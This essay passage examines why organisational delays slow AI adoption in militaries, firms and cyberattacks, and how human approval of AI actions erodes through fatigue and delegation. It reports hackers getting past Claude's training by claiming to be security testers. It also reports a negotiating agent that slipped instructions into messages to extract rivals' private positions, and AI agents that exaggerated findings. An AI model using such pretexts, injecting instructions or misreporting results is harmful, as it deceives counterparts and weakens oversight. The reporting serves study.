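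Approvals for weapons that shoot down drones have also been slow. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to shorten them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Armed forces had by then worried about small drones for years, but even this obvious threat had not made approvals quick.

Some of the delay persists because each armed service prefers to keep its own testers in charge, and Courtney expects the services to resist any joint board for certifying AI. He proposes matching the delay to the risk. Office software would get an automated check within 72 hours, and a service that wanted to use another's tool for intelligence analysis or logistics would have 15 days to review it. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through full testing. This would keep the longest delay for systems whose mistakes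 can kill people, provided that officials can tell which group a system belongs to. That may be hard, since Maven, the best-known American military AI system, has belonged to more than one group.

### Maven, from drone video to Iran

In April 2017, Deputy Defence Secretary Robert Work set up a small team, soon known as Project Maven, to analyse drone video with AI. American drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and software could pick out vehicles and people in it. Within eight months, the team had a first version in use in the Middle East.

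Wider use took much longer. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies, notably the data-analysis firm Palantir, continued the work, and Maven grew into a system that puts satellite images, radar and other reports on one map, suggests targets and helps staff pass them to units that can strike. The army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it in exercises in 2020. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes how soldiers and engineers there improved it together over repeated exercises. The corps estimated that about 20 people could eventually do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

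By February 2024, American forces were using Maven to help choose targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Maven therefore took eight months to reach its first users, almost seven years to reach a large round of strikes, and almost nine to reach this pace. The first users only had to watch a screen with boxes drawn on it. Later users had to change how intelligence officers, planners and gunners worked together, much as factory owners had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors. Nine years is about what Scharre's estimate implies, and nobody seems to have skipped much of the process. Once the war began, only the time people spent on each target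 could still slow the system.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer if several teams worked in parallel. Fifty teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and five teams would have had about seven. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets months earlier. The figure also doesn't show how much of the pace was due to Maven. Without Maven, American aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties on the heaviest days of the 2003 invasion, although a far larger staff chose the targets. At most, the figure shows that a long adoption delay is compatible with a very fast campaign.

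### The school in Minab

One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's summary, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

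Most of these statements could be true together. If an old file listed the building as a military site, the software might have handled the file correctly and an officer might have approved the strike in good faith. People working from the same file without AI could have made the same mistake, but they would have worked through fewer targets a day and might have had time to look for a newer picture. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, somebody had doubts, and it is unclear why those doubts did not stop the strike. Outsiders cannot tell how much AI or haste contributed until the Pentagon publishes how long the reviewers had and what they saw.

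### China's army as a buyer

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its purchases but keeps the most sensitive ones secret. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined public notices of 343 AI contracts from 2020. They estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly comparable to American spending. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies.

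Cole McFaul and colleagues at the same centre studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence companies and their research institutes still led, but universities and young private firms also won a good deal of the work. This suggests that the PLA can bring in civilian technology without waiting for its traditional suppliers to develop it themselves. The PLA also seems to try new models quickly. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models became famous only in January.

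A tender shows that an office wants a product, but not that soldiers ever used it. A list of American contracts would likewise include Maven in 2017 without showing that its adoption took another nine years. Contract notices therefore make adoption look faster than it is in both countries.

The PLA faces obstacles too. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick read 59 articles by Chinese defence experts. Many of the experts thought the PLA lacked good military data, reliable sensors and networks, and adequate ways to test AI, and some doubted that commanders could trust it. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has little recent combat data to train systems on. Procurement has also suffered from corruption. In 2023, the PLA's equipment department publicly asked for tips about wrongdoing in its purchases since 2017, and the authorities have since removed a number of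 senior officers.

In Horowitz's terms, China has plenty of money but an uncertain capacity to reorganise. Its military press has complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions in battle. Leaders who distrust their officers might keep every important decision at the top, which would slow approval. Or they might trust machines more than their officers, and delegate to them sooner than the Americans do. The procurement records can't show which is happening.

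In his June memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Chinese experts' articles suggest a more worried debate in China, though these experts may have little influence on what the PLA does. If American officials overestimate how fast and carelessly the PLA is moving, they will shorten their own delays to keep up with a rival that faces similar ones.

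### Was this a haphazard rush?

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rush by the United States or China to adopt AI haphazardly. The American military is now rushing to adopt AI. Hegseth called military AI a race and told his staff that "speed wins", and Trump ordered the agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay did not cover military AI, but their observation can no longer support the argument that slow adoption limits conflict between armies.

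It is less certain whether the rush is haphazard. The strongest evidence that it is would be a list of tests that the Barrier Removal Board has waived, but the Pentagon has not published one. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that competition can make an institution less tolerant of deep evaluation. That fear is reasonable, and Hegseth's memorandum gives it some support, but it is a prediction about how officials will behave. On the other side, the orders still require testing, an authority to operate still took months in April, and the September software rules added a procedure. An official who thinks the Pentagon has long used too little AI, as its research chief Emil Michael does, could also defend much of the hurry as a way to remove duplicated work, such as the navy's retesting of what the air force has already certified.

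The evidence on China is weaker still. The contract notices show that the PLA is buying widely and sometimes quickly. The experts' complaints about testing could mean either that it is holding systems back or that it is fielding them untested.

In the United States, the push to adopt AI quickly has most clearly affected software that runs on existing networks, while new aircraft and new commands still take years. If the AI systems of two armed forces come into conflict, this will probably happen first in the offices where staff sort intelligence, draft plans and propose targets. Outsiders see least of this work, and the formal rules on autonomous weapons barely apply to it.

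## How far does the limit weaken as organisations delegate more?

Staff who use AI to sort intelligence or write purchase orders can keep anywhere from almost all to almost none of each decision. The more they hand over, the less their organisation slows the system down, and most of the slowing disappears when people stop approving actions one at a time.

### Four stages of delegation

With the least delegation, an AI system only *advises*. Alder's system might suggest a price for an oven, but an employee has to judge whether it is sensible and type it into the price list. At the next stage, the system prepares each action and a person *approves it*. After that, a person may approve a whole *plan*, or only *exceptions* such as orders above £5,000. With the most delegation, a person *sets goals* and looks at the results afterwards.

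| Stage | What still delays an action |
|---|---|
| AI advises | A person has to decide and then do the work |
| A person approves each action | A wait for approval every time |
| A person approves plans or exceptions | One wait for each plan, or for each exception |
| A person sets goals and reviews afterwards | Nothing |

Adoption takes time at all four levels of delegation, but the delay is usually shortest for systems that only give advice, because a system that acts alone needs access to the firm's accounts and someone willing to take responsibility for it. The systems that could act fastest therefore tend to be adopted last.

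In the earlier example, a price change with its own approval took 241 minutes, one for the machine and 240 for the approval. If the manager instead approves a plan of 50 price changes in the same 240 minutes, the whole plan takes 290 minutes, or 5.8 minutes per change. Dropping approval would save only another 4.8 minutes per change. A long plan takes longer to read than a single price, but hardly 50 times as long. A firm that approves whole plans has therefore removed most of the delay, even though a person still gives approval.

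*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human oversight of AI. People *in the loop* approve each decision, but start to rubber-stamp when there is too much to approve. People *on the loop* watch and step in when something looks wrong, but their attention lapses. People *over the loop* set objectives and review overall results, but they learn about harm late. The work recommends combining the three according to what is at stake.

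### What coding agents do without asking

The best measurements of delegation come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, and almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users turned it on in more than 40%.

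Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between an instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't mean that the user caught something dangerous. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing information or a correction, and another 17% were because Claude was slow or doing too much. Watching is also hard when turns are very short or very long. Half of all turns finished within about 45 seconds. Few people watch a screen for as long as the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

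Among the other companies' agents, a person seemed to be involved in 73% of actions, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit. Involvement was lower in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), probably because complex tasks have too many steps to check. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is less reassuring about conflict than about programming mistakes, because organisations affect each other through emails, orders and contracts, which a firm can rarely take back. The 0.8% may therefore include most of the actions that would matter to a rival.

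In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default setting of Claude Code on individual and team plans so that it no longer asks users to approve its actions. An automated check instead reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. Large companies could still choose for themselves, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too.

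Once a host has bought and connected an agent, moving to a later stage of delegation may take an afternoon. For users who had never changed their settings, the delegated share jumped in a single software update, without their employers having to decide anything. Other employers made the change deliberately but just as quickly. Garner Health switched the feature on for all 550 employees through central settings.

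OpenAI's data measure how much work people hand over to agents, but not how much of it they approve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's staff with outside users of its agent Codex. OpenAI employed or paid everyone who wrote the paper. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents at work for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% of employees each ran agents for a combined total of about 71 hours a day or more, about as much as three agents working around the clock. During the week studied, about two thirds of business customers never ran two agents at once, while 29% of OpenAI's staff ran at least five at once.

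Customers could use nearly the same tool as OpenAI's staff, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the customers' organisations. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and work for a company that wants them to use agents. Ordinary firms were therefore still limiting their use of agents in mid-2026. The gap may not last, since the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June.

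Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers rather than relying on a vendor's records. They asked how much freedom developers gave agents in eleven kinds of work, on a scale from close supervision to independence. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. The share of work a firm delegates may therefore depend more on who does the work than on what kind of work it is, and a director won't know that share from reading the company's AI policy alone.

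Nearly all this evidence concerns programming. Software accounted for almost half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of other companies' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Buyers at Alder can't test a contract the way programmers test code, so they may well take longer to stop approving each action.

### Do people read what they approve?

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers of systems whose failure could injure people were more likely than others to approve without looking closely. These answers are self-reported, and the sample came from social media and a paid survey site, but Anthropic's records are consistent with them. Claude Code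 users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Approving plans may involve more judgement than approving actions, although it causes much less delay.

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so people would probably refuse more often in their real jobs. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The low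 stakes can't easily explain that decline, because they were the same throughout the session.

People review an AI system's requests better when the requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, although they spent only about eight seconds on each request. They may have welcomed some of the actions they let through. For example, 88% allowed the assistant to ring the airport and confirm the flight.

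Expertise helps, but not enough to make approval reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

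A trial with heart specialists had better results. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI model's responses. When they worked with the model, they caught most of these details and made fewer errors overall. A cardiologist with one difficult patient has more time and more reason to check than a developer answering the fiftieth request of the day.

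Reviewers may also get worse over months and years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill to notice when a machine does it badly. They recommend rotating reviewers, having them practise their skills and adding deliberate pauses at important points. This is sensible advice, but following it takes time, and most hosts bought their agents to save time.

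Habitual approval weakens the check and shortens the delay. If Alder's manager sits at a screen and approves each request in eight seconds, a price change takes just over a minute instead of four hours. The manager still approves every change, so the delegated share is officially zero. Habit can also lead to formal delegation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not a lasting preference. A system that used past approvals to decide when it could stop asking might gain permanent permission because a manager had approved requests while tired.

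An automated check like Anthropic's may be a better guard against mistakes than a tired person. But it runs almost instantly, which leaves no time for anyone outside the firm to react. It would also be unlikely to block a price cut that the user asked for. If Alder replaced its manager with such a check, its system might become safer for Alder while giving Birch less warning of price cuts.

### Agents that negotiate with other companies

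Some agents already deal directly with other organisations. PYMNTS reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate binding terms with suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), by Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, describes an early trial in which Walmart's buyers decided beforehand what a chatbot could offer and accept. The chatbot then bargained with 89 suppliers over matters such as discounts and payment terms, and reached agreement with 64% of them in an average of eleven days.

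Most of the eleven days presumably passed while the chatbot waited for people at the suppliers to reply, since Walmart's side had no approval delay within the agreed limits. If the suppliers also used agents, this delay could disappear without any change at Walmart.

The law doesn't generally require a person to be involved when a contract is signed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody has reviewed the terms. The host therefore mostly decides what its agent may sign alone. Companies rarely publish these limits, and many may not have settled them, since only 18% of organisations in Gartner's survey had fully defined when AI could act without approval. Alder would probably still send an exclusive contract for a year's ovens to a lawyer, because it is large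 and unusual. A routine renewal with a packing tape supplier would be more natural to delegate.

When both sides use agents, a reviewer may also miss how they reached a deal. Researchers led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro at MIT ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, and opponents routinely walked away from one that focused only on winning. But another successful agent tricked opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions by slipping instructions into its messages, a technique called *prompt injection*. A manager who saw only the finished contract would notice the good price but not how the agent got it.

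### Robert Work's question

Birch can keep approving every action only as long as it can tolerate being slower than Alder. Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary who set up Project Maven, raised the same worry about armed forces. Scharre's slides, *The Terminator Dilemma*, quote him asking how the United States would respond if a competitor used "Terminators" that made faster decisions, "even if they're bad", while American machines still only helped people decide. *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) reports that in March 2016 the Pentagon had no plans to build devices that kill without human input, but Work hinted that an enemy with fewer qualms could change that.

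The worry assumes that speed gives an advantage despite bad decisions, that rivals see this advantage, and that mistakes do less harm than delay.

Whether acting faster helps a force depends on how good its decisions are. Suppose a fast force takes ten actions a day and gets 60% of them right, while a slow force takes two and gets 95% right. If a good action gains one point and a bad one loses one, the fast force gains 2 points a day and the slow one gains 1.8. If a bad action loses two points instead, the fast force loses 2 points a day while the slow one gains 1.7. When a force's average decision loses points, acting faster increases its losses.

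This calculation leaves out contests that can end with the first move. If a ship takes four hours to approve its defence against a missile, the missile will arrive before the approval. Breaking Defense reported that Work himself named missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber operations as areas where machines have to act on their own, within limits that people set beforehand. His question is much harder to dismiss in those areas than in planning a campaign or choosing a supplier. Scharre told Rodriguez that, in most military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology has mattered more than getting it first.

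It is easier to see who is winning in business than in war. Birch can look up Alder's prices every morning. A government can count another country's tanks, but Scharre points out that it may have no way to compare two countries' swarming software except to fight. This uncertainty need not slow the race, because a government can act on fear without proof that faster machines would win. Hegseth issued his orders of January 2026 without waiting for a faster enemy to beat the United States in a war. The argument therefore requires only the weaker assumption that rivals believe speed will win.

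The harm done by mistakes varies most of all. American Patriot missile batteries, which can fire automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003 and killed three airmen. Commanders may accept that risk when missiles are coming in, since the alternative may be worse. For Alder, a wrong price costs an hour's profit on a few ovens, while a bad exclusive contract could cost a year's. A host also has little reason to slow its system down if other people bear most of the harm from the system's mistakes, even when that harm is terrible.

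Competition gives hosts a strong reason to delegate fast defensive tasks and frequent small ones, but a weak reason to delegate large, irreversible decisions. For tasks in between, hosts can quickly change how much they delegate. The Center for Public Integrity reported that designers were building new weapons to require a person's approval before an attack, but that only minor modifications would let the weapons attack without it. An armed force could therefore require approval throughout peacetime and drop the requirement in the first week of a war.

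### Which restraints would survive rivalry?

A restraint on delegation is more likely to last if rivals face it too and no host can remove it alone. A company's own signing rules meet neither condition. Many firms limit what each employee may sign, and they can easily apply the same limits to an AI system. But Alder's directors can raise the £5,000 limit at their next meeting, and they are most likely to do so when Birch is winning. The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons have a similar weakness, because the deputy secretary can waive them for urgent need.

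Rules can also put off a decision. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant later asked to overstep its task, they agreed two times out of three. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had no rules and decided each request case by case. A board that writes "refer to a manager" beside every hard case may get a similar result.

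Insurers are in a better position than directors, because one insurer can set the same terms for many competing firms. So far, some have avoided the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm without cover has more reason to keep a person involved, unless it is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose. Insurers could do more by covering only firms that keep human approval for large contracts, but they would first need enough claims to know how much such a rule would save them.

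Liability should weaken less, because Alder and Birch face the same courts and neither can waive the law. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 to a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. Rulings like this give firms a lasting reason to check what their agents promise customers. They give much less protection to a competitor like Birch, which usually has no claim when it loses a supplier to a rival.

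The EU's AI Act also applies equally to competing firms. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and must stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into questions for employers, such as when not to use the system. But the Act seldom requires a person to approve each decision. It doesn't class oven prices or supplier negotiations as high-risk, and it excludes military AI.

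The EU's timetable has also slipped. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and national governments backed those dates in 2026. The Commission wanted the delay partly because technical standards were late and partly to help European companies compete. Rivalry between economies therefore helped delay a rule that no single firm could have removed to get ahead of its rivals.

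Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is the restraint most likely to survive, though it is also one of the narrowest. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep this control. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's compliance. But both have reason to keep to it, because a faster decision gains them little as long as some of their missiles would survive a first strike, and a mistaken one could destroy both countries. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report an attack because he reasoned that a real one would involve far more missiles.

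Even if humans control the launch, AI can still shape the warning that leaders receive. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate how likely an American surprise attack was. Soviet agents fed it worthless reports because their superiors judged them on how much they sent in. Scharre told Rodriguez that a modern system might put the chance of an attack at 70%, with no good way to check the figure because nobody has data on what such an attack looks like.

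## Which actors does the delay not bind?

Alder adopts AI slowly because it has managers to persuade, old records to connect and customers who might sue. Hackers can ignore most of these obstacles, and a newly founded company has no old records, so both skip some of the steps that delay other firms and ministries. People who defend computer systems are still held back, because they aren't safe until their own slow organisations have acted.

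### Hackers with ordinary accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that attackers need not wait for organisational adoption, and an example soon followed. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

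Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, testing for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. At its peak, it made several requests a second. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as the move from looking around to breaking in.

The hackers skipped procurement and authorisation almost entirely. They needed accounts, but no finance department had to sign a licence and no lawyer had to decide what the system was allowed to do. Claude's training was an obstacle, so they told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They did some integration, building software to divide the work into small tasks and pass them to several copies of Claude, but they had no stock ledger to connect and relied mostly on free tools that security testers already use.

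The hackers kept the approval step, and it hardly slowed them. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Even a ten-minute review after one hour of work would add only a sixth to the time. These figures leave out the time requests spent waiting for review, but that was probably short, since approving them may be most of a hacker's job. By contrast, a price change at Alder takes four hours to approve because the manager has other work.

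The AI also made many mistakes. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But hackers can tolerate a much less reliable system than most firms. Alder would get rid of a buying agent that invented suppliers' prices, while hackers lose little from a failed break-in and can try the next target. Hackers can therefore start using AI for a task long before a careful firm would trust it with similar work.

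Anthropic published no technical traces from the victims' systems, so outsiders largely have to trust its estimates. It banned the accounts over ten days as it worked out the extent of the operation, but no vendor could do that to hackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

### A theft that took five months

Other attacks still depend on slow human work. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation (the title gives the sum in Singapore dollars). In June, an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team that handles its digital wallets. In September, another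 engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive online and downloaded malicious code. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

The hackers prepared for nearly five months, then took the first coins in four minutes. Better AI might have shortened the preparation, but they would still have needed an engineer who wanted a new job and believed the interview was real.

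AI played one part in the theft, on 20 October, when the hackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two colleagues' machines. The security executive Ori Segal considered this the only new thing about the theft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The hackers did not have to wait to adopt this tool because Binance had already deployed it and given it access to internal systems. A company that had adopted such tools more slowly would have given them one less way in.

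An internal alert warned Binance staff of large transfers, and they suspended withdrawals and froze about $2.85 billion in assets. But they had no ready procedure for cancelling the permissions the hackers had obtained, and building one during the theft slowed them down, AsiaOne reports. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Binance could respond by itself, but when a flaw affects widely used software, thousands of organisations have to repair it separately, even though one person or AI system can find it by studying a single copy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The AI also confirmed the flaws and drafted a repair, or *patch*, for each.

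A draft patch gives no protection until people install it. The software's maintainers first have to check that it works. Each organisation then has to find out which of its machines need it, test whether it breaks anything else and choose a time to restart them. A hospital may have to wait until no patient depends on a machine before restarting it. AI can help identify the machines and run the tests, but someone still has to accept the risk of changing a working system.

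Organisations are falling behind in repairing software flaws. In the 2026 edition of an annual study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company, attackers got in through such flaws in 31% of cases, more than by any other route. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of critical flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and the typical time to repair one fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

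Attackers have sped up. Google's researchers track when attackers first exploit a flaw relative to the release of its patch. The average moved from 63 days after the patch in 2018 to seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* calls exploitation before a patch is released routine. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could pull it down a long way.

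Together, these figures suggest that a flaw may stay open to attack for about seven weeks, though they come from different samples and may not be measured from the same day. The risk is greater when organisations depend on each other. Suppose a hacker could reach Alder's customer records through any of twenty suppliers that use the same faulty software, and each supplier has a 50% chance of having fixed it within 43 days. If the suppliers act independently, the chance that all twenty have fixed it by then is about one in a million. Even if each supplier had a 90% chance, the chance that all twenty had fixed it would be only about 12%.

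Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in such attacks more to organisations' growing difficulty in keeping up with patches than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. But human hackers could already exploit the patching backlog, so organisations have little margin against faster attackers. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell AI or security products, so they gain if people take the warning seriously, but Verizon's figures give some reason to do so anyway.

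### Replacing the internet's encryption

A flaw in encryption takes much longer to fix, because organisations have to replace the method itself. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

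Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Three days earlier, the US government had called on all organisations to hurry, and eight large technology companies supported that call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). American and British authorities aim to complete the wider upgrade by the start of 2031, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026). Even if everyone is on time, some organisations could finish three and a half years after the two AI companies.

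Organisations need the time because they have to find every program and device that uses the old encryption methods, including some whose makers no longer exist. Both ends of a connection must support the new method, so a bank can't drop the old one while its cash machines still depend on it. Switching later doesn't protect data that somebody has already copied. A thief can store encrypted files for years and read them once a way to decrypt them exists.

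Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to give defenders time by withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. Nobody knows how much time this will give them. The companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and if two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third probably can too.

Slow adoption sometimes helps defenders. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The US standards agency was still evaluating HAWK and no system in regular use relied on it, so nobody had to replace anything. A firm that had rushed to adopt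 HAWK would have had to replace it. But delay still leaves people exposed to flaws in what they already use.

### AI companies as their own customers

An AI company doesn't have to procure its own models, and its engineers can use them before the public can. Integration is also faster because few people know better than those engineers how to connect a model to the company's code and data. Managers still have to decide what the model may do, and staff still check some of its work.

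OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much research the company's agents can do. In October, the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over.

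From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Serving code has to fit into a large system already in use, so the agents may have failed more often there partly because of the kind of integration work that slows ordinary firms.

Research also speeds up by less than these success rates suggest. Suppose every task takes a researcher three hours, and the researcher does whatever the agent fails to finish. At 23% success, people do 77% of the tasks, so the team completes 1/0.77, or about 1.3 times as many tasks in the same hours as it would without agents. At 46%, it completes 1/0.54, or about 1.85 times as many. Doubling the success rate therefore raises the pace by only about 40%. Checking the agents' work and waiting for free computers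 to run experiments would reduce the gain, while useful parts of the agents' failed attempts would add to it. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to judge how fast this is going. The evaluation group METR tests publicly available models on skills needed for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

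AI companies also pay less to use their models than their customers do. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Over 220 working days, that would be more than half a million dollars per person. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, but Alder would have to pay the list price. This gap may close fairly soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. If prices followed, $2,400 of work would cost $150 or less after two years.

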